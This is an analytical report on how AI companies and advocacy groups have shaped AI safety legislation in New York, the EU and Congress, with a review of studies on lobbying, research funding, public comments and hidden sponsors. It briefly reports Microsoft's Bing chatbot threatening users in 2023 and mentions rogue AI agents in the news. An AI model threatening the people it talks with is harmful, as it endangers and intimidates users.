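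Still, the wish for consistency with California can't fully explain why the bill was weakened. New York could have matched California's reporting format and kept its ban on dangerous releases, which didn't conflict with California's law. The bill passed in June with enough votes to override a veto, and no election or public backlash had turned legislators against it since then. Industry pressure seems the most likely reason Hochul began by proposing California's law, although her own caution could have led to the same proposal. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, also attributes the changes to a conflict between that pressure and the sponsors' aims.

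### Europe's code of practice and the proposed delays

After the EU passed its AI Act, the dispute over frontier models moved to the details of the rules. The act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. Independent experts wrote the code with about a thousand participants, publishing three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text in July 2025.

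*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) states that the drafters diluted the code at every stage until protections for human rights became optional. The third draft did move risks to fundamental rights onto an optional list. The final text requires companies to consider such risks, but only four dangers require assessment in every case: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. "Diluted" therefore fairly describes what happened to protections for fundamental rights. It is less accurate for catastrophic risk, where the code still goes further than California's law by calling for outside evaluators in many cases.

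Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that AI companies had dedicated workshops with the experts in charge of the drafts, while civil society groups had less access. This is good evidence that the companies had an opportunity to influence the code. But the code was voluntary, so the drafters needed companies to sign it whether or not anyone lobbied them. The US government was also pressing the European Commission to relax its rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the final code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

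Companies' campaign for delay is easier to compare with its outcome because they made a specific request. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission for a two-year delay to the duties for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. The Commission publicly refused, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025. That November, however, it proposed postponing most of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, with a longer delay for AI inside regulated products.

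The Commission supported about half of what the companies had requested, but not the half that concerned frontier developers. Birhane and colleagues describe the Commission as uncritically adopting industry's call for simplification. However, the technical standards that companies needed to comply were running late, which justifies some delay and explains why the Commission delayed the high-risk rules and not the others. Late standards don't explain the wider effort to simplify Europe's digital laws, which civil society groups opposed. That effort was driven much more by fears that the EU was falling behind economically, which companies had encouraged but not invented.

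### Attempts to block state laws

At the federal level, opponents of state AI laws needed Congress to pass a new law. The House approved a ten-year ban on state AI laws on 22 May 2025 as part of a large budget bill, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz supported federal preemption, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly against the ban. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors also opposed it.

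Senate rules forbid provisions in a budget bill that have little to do with the budget, so the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. States could either regulate AI or receive the funding. The change solved the procedural problem but gave rural states a new reason to object. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety laws and some others. Blackburn abandoned the deal within days, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

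That vote makes preemption look less popular than it was. Cruz, who had led the push for preemption, voted to remove the ban once it was clear the ban would fail. Before Blackburn changed sides, supporters thought they had a real chance. The defeat is still striking because the richest companies in the dispute had the support of the House, the White House and a Senate committee chairman. Many conservatives who had no quarrel with the AI industry in general opposed the ban out of concern for federalism and child safety.

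Republican leaders tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported. They failed to get preemption into the annual defense bill, according to The American Prospect. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes what followed:

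- The order told the attorney general to set up a task force that does nothing except fight state AI laws in court. It also barred states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" from receiving some broadband money, which revived the Senate's idea without a vote.
- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard."
- In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law implicitly overrides measures such as Colorado's AI Act.

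The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws. But a president can still make it harder for a state to keep its law. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's act, which covered the use of AI in important decisions about people, not frontier safety. Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled. It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed, because Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original act in 2024, and legislators had already postponed it once.

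### From preemption to a federal minimum

Over the next six months, the leading federal proposal moved away from what the industry wanted. The June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have suspended state laws for three years. They revised it over seven weeks of comments and narrowed its preemption of state laws, according to Capitol Releases, then introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act.

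The narrower version still seriously threatened the laws that the movement for regulation had won. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets of this ban. In return, the largest developers would have faced yearly audits, which California had dropped, and continuing assessment by licensed outside organizations. The commerce secretary could also have suspended a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying.

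In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER. Outside evaluators would have certified themselves, and the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court before blocking a dangerous model. The draft would have overridden the same three state laws and also stopped state courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. Its provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research were better. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the draft's preemption language "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

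The leak is unusually useful because the public sees most companies' wishes only in letters and slogans. Anyone can now compare Anthropic's preferred wording with whatever Congress eventually passes. The leak also complicates the usual picture of the two political networks, because Anthropic, which had given $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, wanted Congress to override strong state laws too, at least in that draft.

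Trahan's revision of 19 November abandoned the earlier approach. Under what she calls "floor preemption," state laws that protect people more than the federal act would remain in force, and weaker ones would be preempted. Twenty advocacy groups had requested something close to this in their September letter to Senate leaders. That similarity suggests the movement influenced the bill, just as the same kind of comparison suggests industry influence in New York. In both cases, though, the changes could have had other causes. Rogue AI agents had been in the news since July, and Democrats had since won control of Congress, so Trahan had less need of Republican votes in the House and might have revised the bill without the letter.

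The bill may have lost its Republican sponsor because of her change. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, although Trahan is still talking to him. The SAFE AI Act does have a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who praised it for leaving room for states "to set safeguards of their own" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy's support matters because a bill in 2027 will still need President Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

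Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills before Congress in early December 2026. It would let a federal AI center limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require people to oversee AI research. But most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would not have to comply with most of them until mid-2028.

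### Money and the advantage of the status quo

These outcomes fit the largest study of whether money decides what becomes law, though they would look odd if it did. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry, Marie Hojnacki, David Kimball and Beth Leech followed 98 issues in Washington from 1999 to 2002. They chose the issues by asking a sample of lobbyists about their recent work, so the study was not limited to famous fights. They then interviewed people on the various sides and recorded each side's resources and the outcome.

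Four years later, policy had not changed on about 60% of the issues. The side with more money, lobbyists or members won only slightly more often than expected by chance. Baumgartner and his colleagues give two main reasons. Lobbying coalitions are usually mixed, so rich and poor groups often end up on the same side. Existing policy also already reflects the advantages of wealth, because wealthy interests won many of the earlier fights. A company that spends heavily to keep a favorable law in place succeeds if policy doesn't change.

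The study gives reason not to assume that a large budget brings success, but it is a limited guide to AI. It ended before super PACs existed, and it dealt with Washington, where hundreds of people can block a bill, whereas a lobbyist in Albany may need to persuade only the governor.

The absence of a federal rule on frontier AI helps companies resist federal safety legislation, but it also helps their opponents resist preemption of state laws. Supporters of a federal safety law for developers have to get it through committees, both chambers and the president, while opponents need to stop it only once. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by September 2026, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor*). States are free to regulate until Congress stops them, so companies and their allies have to pass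 a law to get preemption. They failed twice in 2025 despite having much more money than their opponents.

State laws also change the status quo. Before September 2025, opponents in California could win by blocking a frontier law, but now they would have to repeal or override one. Within three months, SB 53 became Hochul's starting point in New York, so the concessions companies had obtained in California carried over. A weak early law can greatly limit later ones, and critics of Hochul's rewrite had good reason to worry about this.

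But even weak state laws give the movement something to bargain with in Washington. A company that wants one national standard can't get it by blocking every federal bill, since that leaves the state laws in force. It has to offer enough protection to win votes for a federal law, or persuade the courts to override the state laws, which Congress has refused to do. The movement must choose between accepting a federal law that limits the states and waiting for a stronger one. Its supporters lose less by waiting while states can still pass new laws, but waiting also leaves developers without a federal regulator as their models improve.

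## What interviews, news coverage and public comments show about industry influence

Bill histories begin with a first draft, so they leave out what led the legislator to write the bill. Companies may exert much of their influence before then, through the experts officials consult, the arguments they hear most often and the research they read. Academics have looked for this influence by interviewing people who work on AI policy, labeling news articles and Senate testimony, and counting the sources in public comments. Their studies are useful for describing how companies try to persuade officials, but none measures how often companies succeed.

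### Interviews with policy experts

In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

Agenda-setting, which means steering officials toward some problems and solutions and away from others, came up in 15 interviews. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds," where they know far more than officials. Other experts described companies warning of an arms race with China, or offering their own voluntary safety policies as the natural starting point for a law. Experts named advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews, and academic capture, meaning company influence over universities and think tanks, in ten. Only four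 considered donations and gifts important, which now looks dated, since Leading the Future launched 18 months later.

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or no rules. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, and two of those doubted that this applied to AI. One said the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs." This is mild evidence against the bootlegger explanation of why some AI companies support safety rules.

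The study by Wei and colleagues is only mild evidence because of who took part. They found their experts through professional lists, web searches and referrals, and did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most of the experts worked at universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The counts therefore show which kinds of influence such people notice, and the list may have prompted some answers. An expert who attends policy dinners will mention them, but a phone call between a chief executive and a senator might not come up.

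### Counting capture in news stories

Birhane and colleagues tried to quantify a much wider range of conduct. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring conferences and "playing victim," and found 249 instances in 100 news articles.

The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 stories about AI regulation and capture that they had collected in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, chosen to cover the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. To select these, the researchers ran searches that returned 24,629 results, kept the Reuters stories with relevant titles, and took a sample.

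The choice of articles greatly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the stories from the forum but 3% of those from Reuters. The revolving door, in which people move between government and industry jobs, appeared in 24% of the forum stories and 5% of the Reuters stories. All the forum stories contained some form of capture, as expected, since researchers had saved them for that reason.

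Even the Reuters figures don't measure how common capture is. Reporters write more about conflict and scandal than about uneventful meetings, and they can't write about lobbying they never hear of. The list is also very broad. It includes governments that adopt the industry's framing of an issue, so an official who sincerely believes a rule would harm innovation can add to the total. It also includes disputed readings of privacy and copyright law, although a company that breaks a law has not necessarily influenced anyone who writes or enforces it.

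The labels were hard to apply. Two researchers read each of the 100 articles separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion, which doesn't show that another team would choose the same labels. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure the extent of capture, so their advice that policymakers treat it as an emergency needs other support.

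The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 of the articles, complaints about red tape in 15, and appeals to competitiveness in 12. Complaints about inconsistent rules appeared in only seven. The sample ended two months before the House voted to block state AI laws, so the argument against a "patchwork" of state laws may have become prominent only when companies had a preemption bill to support.

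### Evidence in public comments

Federal agencies often have to invite public comments before they issue a rule, and they also request comments while still gathering information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has warned of "information capture", in which well-funded participants submit so much technical material that officials struggle to assess it and other groups can't keep up. AI companies seem well placed to do this because they know more about their products than anyone else.

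Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of industry influence in 40 federal dockets, the public files that agencies keep on a proposed rule or request for information. They started with 13,698 comments on AI and removed copies from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. They then used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited. In a check against comments they had labeled by hand, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on the format.

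Longer comments cite more sources, so the researchers compared comments of equal length.

| Who wrote the comment | Expected citations in a comment of typical length | Rate ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.62 |
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.67 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 2.15 |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 2.32 |
| Universities | 9.6 | 2.40 |

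The rate ratio compares each group's citation rate with that of businesses. Civil society's ratio of 2.32 means that an advocacy group would be expected to cite about 2.3 times as many sources as a company in a comment of the same length on the same docket. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited at about eight times the rate of businesses.

This result makes it harder to argue that companies swamp regulators with information, at least through public comments. The interviews point the same way, since only one of the 17 that Wei and colleagues held produced an example of information overload. But the comparison leaves several possibilities open:

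- Holding length constant removes sheer volume from the comparison. A company that sends 60 pages can still overwhelm an agency, even if it cites few sources per page.
- The researchers excluded reports and other documents attached to a comment, which is where a company might put most of its technical material.
- A company can describe its own systems without citing anything, and officials may have no other source for that information.
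- Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Companies may leave the detailed legal work to the associations that represent them.

The category of businesses also covers firms of every kind, so the averages may not describe OpenAI or Google.

Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, as food companies did in an earlier study of public health consultations, but found no reliable difference. Only 38 organizations produced 55% of the self-citations, and 13 of them were civil society groups and ten were businesses. The researchers call civil society groups "honest brokers" because they cite many kinds of sources and so leave officials with more options. That goes too far, since the study did not examine how commenters used their sources, and an advocacy group can cite many kinds of sources that all support its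 position.

It is also unknown whether the citations changed any rules, and many of the dockets never led to one. In Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which Tran and her coauthors mention, about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite a comment mainly to show a court that they read it.

### What senators heard

Congressional hearings give companies a more direct route to legislators. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach identified three beliefs that industry witnesses promoted and senators shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop its development, and American companies need to build it in line with American values.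 According to Leach, these beliefs made strict regulation seem either impossible or unpatriotic.

The quotations show that senators and executives talked about AI in similar ways, but they are much weaker evidence that the senators got their ideas from the executives. For example, Leach quotes an Nvidia executive who said that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle," and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive testified at the third. Senator Chris Coons likewise contrasted Chinese and American values at the first hearing, before either executive Leach quotes on the subject had appeared.

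The largest estimate of AI's benefits, $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. People can believe in AI's potential and still want to restrain it. Many fear advanced AI because they expect it to be powerful.

It is also hard to say how far industry dominated the witness list. Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of 16 participants, but the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses and labels only eight of them simply as tech industry. Five more had some past or present connection to the industry, including Helen Toner, who had left OpenAI's board, William Saunders, who had left its staff, and Yoshua Bengio, another signatory of the pause letter. Counting such people as industry voices would badly misrepresent what the senators heard.

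### Safety claims as a defense against oversight

A company can also influence the agenda by presenting itself as already safe. Tran and colleagues summarize Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) as arguing that companies' technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight toward voluntary standards that favor the companies. If officials accept a company's own tests as proof of safety, they have less reason to require outside inspection.

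Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had the same concern, and pointed to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. One said that such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Another said that companies treat demographic diversity in AI-generated text and images as "the holy grail" of AI ethics. The researchers add that such measures are often misleading stand-ins for the harms in question, and can distract from broader concerns such as AI's effects on jobs and inequality.

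Later events support only part of this argument. SB 53 requires safety frameworks of a kind that several developers had already adopted, so the companies' voluntary practices shaped the law and made it easier to write, but did not prevent it. A company can abandon a voluntary policy at any time, whereas a developer now faces civil penalties in California if it fails to follow its published framework.

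### Company money in AI research

Officials who don't want to rely on companies for advice often turn to universities, so company funding of research matters. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry. They asked readers to imagine a 2019 health policy conference at which tobacco companies had paid for many of the speakers and much of the event. It was normal for technology companies to fund computer science conferences this way. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, the Abdallas found that a large majority of computer science faculty had at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for them.

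The history of tobacco-funded research is a serious warning, especially for research on AI's harms and on policy, where an inconvenient finding could cost AI companies money. Scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to find that secondhand smoke caused lung cancer, and the industry promoted research on asbestos as another cause of the disease. The comparison is much weaker for other AI research. Tobacco companies paid for health research largely to defend their product, while AI companies need computer scientists to build theirs. Most of their funding for universities would probably exist even if nobody had ever proposed an AI law.

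Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* how funding can bias a field even if every scientist in it is honest. Scientists start out with different topics, methods and hunches. A company funds those whose work tends to suit its interests and doesn't interfere with what they do. The money helps them run more studies, publish more papers and get better jobs, where they train students and review other people's work. Eventually the published research favors the company, although nobody has changed their mind or hidden a result. A former congressional staffer described the same practice to Wei and colleagues, saying that companies support people who already sincerely share their views. The Harvard sugar review raised the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

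Companies can also make choices within a study that favor a convenient result. In one paper on the benefits of Facebook for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted findings that chance alone would produce up to one time in ten. Studies of possible harm to the 2020 election, which Meta conducted with outside academics, used a stricter test. One of these studies found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who had stopped using the platform and treated it as statistically insignificant, though it would have passed the test in the well-being paper. The stricter test is good practice when researchers check many outcomes at once, so the difference is evidence of an inconsistent standard, not of a rigged study.

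The most detailed count of company ties concerns social media research, not AI. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for, received money from, or published with employees of Meta, Google, Microsoft or X within the period that each journal's disclosure rules cover. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers mentioned any. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

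These findings strongly support better disclosure, but they are a weaker reason to distrust half of the research. Past collaboration was the most common tie, so a scientist who once co-wrote a paper with a Google employee could count the same as one with a grant from Meta. But public records also miss a lot of funding. When the researchers checked them against journal editors' résumés, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

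Papers on how people share misinformation had more industry ties than average, while papers on how platforms work had fewer. That would suit companies that prefer to blame users rather than product design for harm. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether companies changed what scientists studied or supported scientists who already had those interests.

There is less evidence about AI research itself. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers with industry funding attract more citations and increasingly cite one another instead of work without it. Company funding may be making this research insular, but companies also own most of the computing power, so researchers who study the largest models have to cite their work. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) tracks the share of language processing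 papers with at least one industry-affiliated author. Readers can see an affiliation on the first page, but they are much less likely to learn about a consulting contract or an old grant.

The same questions apply to critics of the industry. The lab behind the study of 100 news articles discloses in the paper that it receives money from the MacArthur Foundation, the Luminate Foundation and part of the Omidyar Group. The social media study has two authors from a university center that has received money and computing credits from Microsoft, which they also disclose. Foundations don't sell AI models, but like companies, they can choose to fund scientists who share their views.

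### The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that demanding more evidence before regulating may favor companies if they hold much of the evidence and fund many of the people who study it. They want policy to rest on evidence, but they think a very high standard of proof can stop anyone from collecting the evidence.

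They first argue that the existing evidence is lopsided. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of what went wrong. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily test whether a model makes openly racist statements, but it is harder to detect subtle bias or predict effects on a whole society. And a record without disasters is weak evidence that an unprecedented one won't happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986.

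They then distinguish substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do, from process rules, which govern how it works and what it records. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and his coauthors accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents would produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. As of February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. California and New York have since required several of the others.

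Casper and his coauthors cite past industries that called for more research in order to put off regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay." They also invite readers to guess whether quotations come from the AI debate or from earlier fights over tobacco and climate change. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about smoking in 1965, and another is from a 2024 letter against SB 1047 by California members of Congress. The quotations sound alike, but this proves little, because someone who honestly thought the evidence was weak would use the same words.

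Acting too early can also do harm. A rule aimed at the wrong danger can burden developers for years without making anyone safer, and legislators rarely hurry to repeal it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that haste can lead to capture, because lawmakers who don't understand a technology seek advice from the dominant companies that do. Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who are strong critics of industry influence, accept part of this argument. They write in their 2025 article that policies which threaten an industry's profits should follow "clear evidence of harm" and a lack of good alternatives.

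Neither point much weakens the case for process rules. If lawmakers depend on companies because the companies have all the information, requiring companies to share it should reduce that dependence. But Casper and his coauthors are too quick to treat process rules as nearly free. Their list includes independent risk assessments, which cost far more than filling in a registration form. California dropped such assessments from SB 53 after companies objected. An assessment that a developer must finish before releasing a model can also delay the release, much as a substantive rule would.

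Many people who ask for more evidence are clearly sincere. In the best-known academic appeal, a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 others argued that evidence of risk should meet a high standard before lawmakers adopt policies that are hard to reverse. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* criticizes the article for vague goals and for not disclosing the company ties of five authors, including Meta's vice president for AI research. Bommasani and his coauthors later added a note but still did not name the companies, as they should have. Yet they also favored incident reporting and asked policymakers to look into transparency requirements. In 2025, Bommasani helped lead the California report that shaped SB 53. Governor Newsom, who had called for empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, then signed SB 53.

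Tran and colleagues suspect that industry's calls for evidence are partly a delaying tactic, because businesses cite so little evidence in their own comments. Their data can't show this, since the firms that cite few sources may not be the ones calling for evidence. Asking people what evidence they would accept, and whether they support rules that would help collect it, is more informative.

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in December 2024 that AI needed new rules only once people understood its marginal risks, meaning those beyond the risks of existing computer systems. That is a reasonable standard for banning a model but a poor reason to oppose incident reporting, which would help reveal those risks. It is unclear from the firm's record whether it was objecting to bans or to reporting. One group it backs fought the original RAISE Act, which contained both, and another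 supported the final version, which dropped the ban but kept the reporting.

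## What experiments and surveys show about hidden sponsors

A company that works through a front group presumably expects people to trust the group more than they would trust the company. Experiments partly support this expectation. They also suggest that exposing the sponsor hurts its reputation, but there is much less evidence that exposure reverses the group's effect on people's opinions. Almost none of this research deals with AI, so applying it to AI campaigns takes some guesswork.

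### Real front groups and their sponsors

*The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007) followed 204 students at three Midwestern universities through four weekly sessions. Each student initially supported government action on one of three issues: protecting wetlands, controlling Medicare drug prices, or reducing litter. In the second week, 116 read a general warning about front groups, and the other 88 read an unrelated magazine column.

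In the third week, everyone read a press release based on the website of a real group whose name hid its aims. Citizens for Better Medicare, for example, opposed federal price controls. In the fourth week, everyone read a news story that exposed the group and named one corporate sponsor (ExxonMobil, Merck or Pepsi-Cola). The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| | At the start | After the front group's message | After the exposé |
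| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support for government action, students who read no warning | 5.51 | 5.13 | 5.27 |
| Support for government action, students who read the warning | 5.62 | 5.45 | 5.70 |
| Front group's reputation, all students | 4.57 | 4.87 | 3.94 |
| Corporate sponsor's reputation, all students | 5.08 | 5.23 | 4.55 |

Across all the students, support fell from 5.57 to 5.31, about a fifth of a standard deviation, then recovered to 5.52. Pfau and his coauthors concluded that exposure "totally negates" a front group's influence, but that conclusion depends on the students who had read the warning. Among the unwarned students, support fell by 0.38 points and recovered by only 0.14, a little more than a third of the loss. Few people who see a front group's advertisement have just read a warning about front groups, so the unwarned students are the better guide, although a group of 88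 gives only a rough estimate.

The design also makes the changes in support hard to interpret. The researchers selected students who favored government action, and people who give an unusually favorable answer one week tend to give a more average one later. So some of the first drop may have nothing to do with the press release. Everyone read the exposé, so some of the recovery may be the press release's effect wearing off. Nobody read the same arguments under ExxonMobil's own name, so the experiment can't show how much hiding the sponsor mattered.

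The evidence of reputational damage is more convincing because the effect was much larger. The sponsors' reputations ended about half a point below where they had started. Exposure may therefore be better at deterring hidden sponsorship than at undoing its effects, at least for companies that sell to the public. It would probably deter a group of investors less if few voters have heard of them.

### Astroturf websites and fake comments

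Charles Cho and colleagues (2011) tested astroturfing on global warming, a subject where companies had used it. People who visited astroturf websites became less certain about the causes of global warming and the part humans play in it than people who visited the websites of real grassroots groups. But the two kinds of website also made opposite arguments, so the result shows only that a website casting doubt on climate science can create doubt. A website openly run by an oil company might have the same effect.

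Thomas Zerback, Florian Töpfl and Maria Knöpfle (2021) ran a much larger experiment, with 2,353 participants. Participants saw invented Facebook news items on three issues involving Russia, each with two fake pro-Russian comments underneath. The comments shifted readers' opinions and made them less certain. Some participants had first read one of three kinds of warning. According to EU vs Disinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation, a warning helped only if it rebutted the exact argument in the fake comments, and that protection soon wore off.

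In a companion study, Zerback and Töpfl found that a few fake comments also changed what readers thought the public believed. In lobbying, this may matter more than changing readers' own opinions. For example, the broadband industry's comments to the FCC in 2017 could serve as evidence of public support whether or not they persuaded anyone.

The two sets of results conflict on whether a general warning helps. A warning gave Pfau's students some protection, though Pfau and his coauthors call the effect weak. Zerback's larger study is better evidence, and it suggests that warning people about front groups does little. A group that wants to counter a hidden campaign would probably do better to answer the campaign's specific claims repeatedly.

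### What disclosure does to an advertisement

The best way to measure the effect of hiding a sponsor is to show people the same advertisement under different names. Stafford, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Online political adverts*, did this in Britain with real Facebook advertisements about climate change, sex education and shipbuilding. They labeled each one as coming from Labour, the Conservatives, or an unfamiliar group with a name such as "Keep Britain Afloat." Participants rated how interesting and trustworthy the advertisement was and said whether they would click on it.

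In all three experiments, people could respond more favorably to the other party's message when it came from an apparently neutral group than when it carried the party's name. Theory had not clearly predicted this. Some psychologists think people distrust a source by default when they can't find a reason to trust it, which would make an unknown name a handicap. Stafford and colleagues also cite American research in which advertisements from unknown groups were more persuasive than advertisements from candidates. However, their own experiments measured interest and trust, and people can trust an advertisement without changing their minds.

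Dowling and Wichowsky (2013), in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, tested what happens when people learn who paid. They showed 1,213 participants a real attack advertisement from the 2010 Senate race in Missouri, in which the super PAC American Crossroads criticized the Democrat, Robin Carnahan. Some participants then saw more information about the money behind it. Raw Story (2013) summarized the effects:

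- A plain list of the top five donors and the amounts they gave made the advertisement less effective.
- A news article that named the top donors had no apparent effect.
- A news article about the group keeping its donors secret weakened the advertisement most.

Dowling and Wichowsky compare the plain list to a nutrition label, which people may notice because it is short and direct. The finding about secrecy is awkward for both AI networks, especially Public First, which relies more on anonymous donors for its election money.

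Other results are less encouraging for supporters of disclosure. Lesenyie's policy brief for UC Davis reports experiments on disclosure that gives only the group's name. In most cases, an advertisement with that label worked no differently from one with no label. In an experiment that YouGov described, participants read about a hypothetical attack advertisement, and their support for the candidate hardly varied with the advertisement's sponsor, though YouGov called the results only suggestive. Most details about campaign money also stop affecting people's choices once they know the candidates' party, ideology and experience. Money from outside the state is an exception, which could matter for AI donors based largely in California.

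On this evidence, disclosure helps most when the advertisement itself names the donors. Viewers learn almost nothing from being told that American Mission paid for an advertisement, but they might recognize the name of a venture capital firm. The evidence therefore supports the DISCLOSE Act's requirement that advertisements identify top funders more than it supports the common hope that journalists will report the names and voters will remember them.

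### Support for AI regulation

Voters lean toward regulation, so opponents of AI rules have a reason to hide who is behind their messages. Pew Research Center, which runs its own surveys, reported in April 2025 that 58% of American adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. In a Gallup survey from the same spring, 80% wanted to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had no obvious interest in exaggerating support for rules, since former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded it to promote American technological leadership.

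Neither survey asked about a particular law. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was similarly general. It asked people in seven countries to rate on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that "AI requires regulation." People broadly agreed, and neither their ideology nor their trust in government made a clear difference. But they could agree without accepting any trade-offs, and a supporter of SB 53 and a supporter of a weak federal standard could give the same answer.

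Several polls in 2026 asked whether AI is moving too fast. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (Blue Rose Research, 2026) reports a January survey of 8,559 people in which 57% said AI was advancing too fast and 26% said the pace was right. Politico's April poll found that 44% thought AI was developing too quickly, and *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of voters held this view in September. The pollsters used different samples and questions, which can easily produce gaps of this size, so these figures don't show that concern fell and then rose again.

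Small changes in a poll's wording can shift the results enough that either side can accurately quote one in its favor. When Blue Rose Research asked about AI's long-term impact on society, pessimists outnumbered optimists 39% to 18%. When it asked about the "future development" of AI, optimists were slightly ahead, 44% to 41%.

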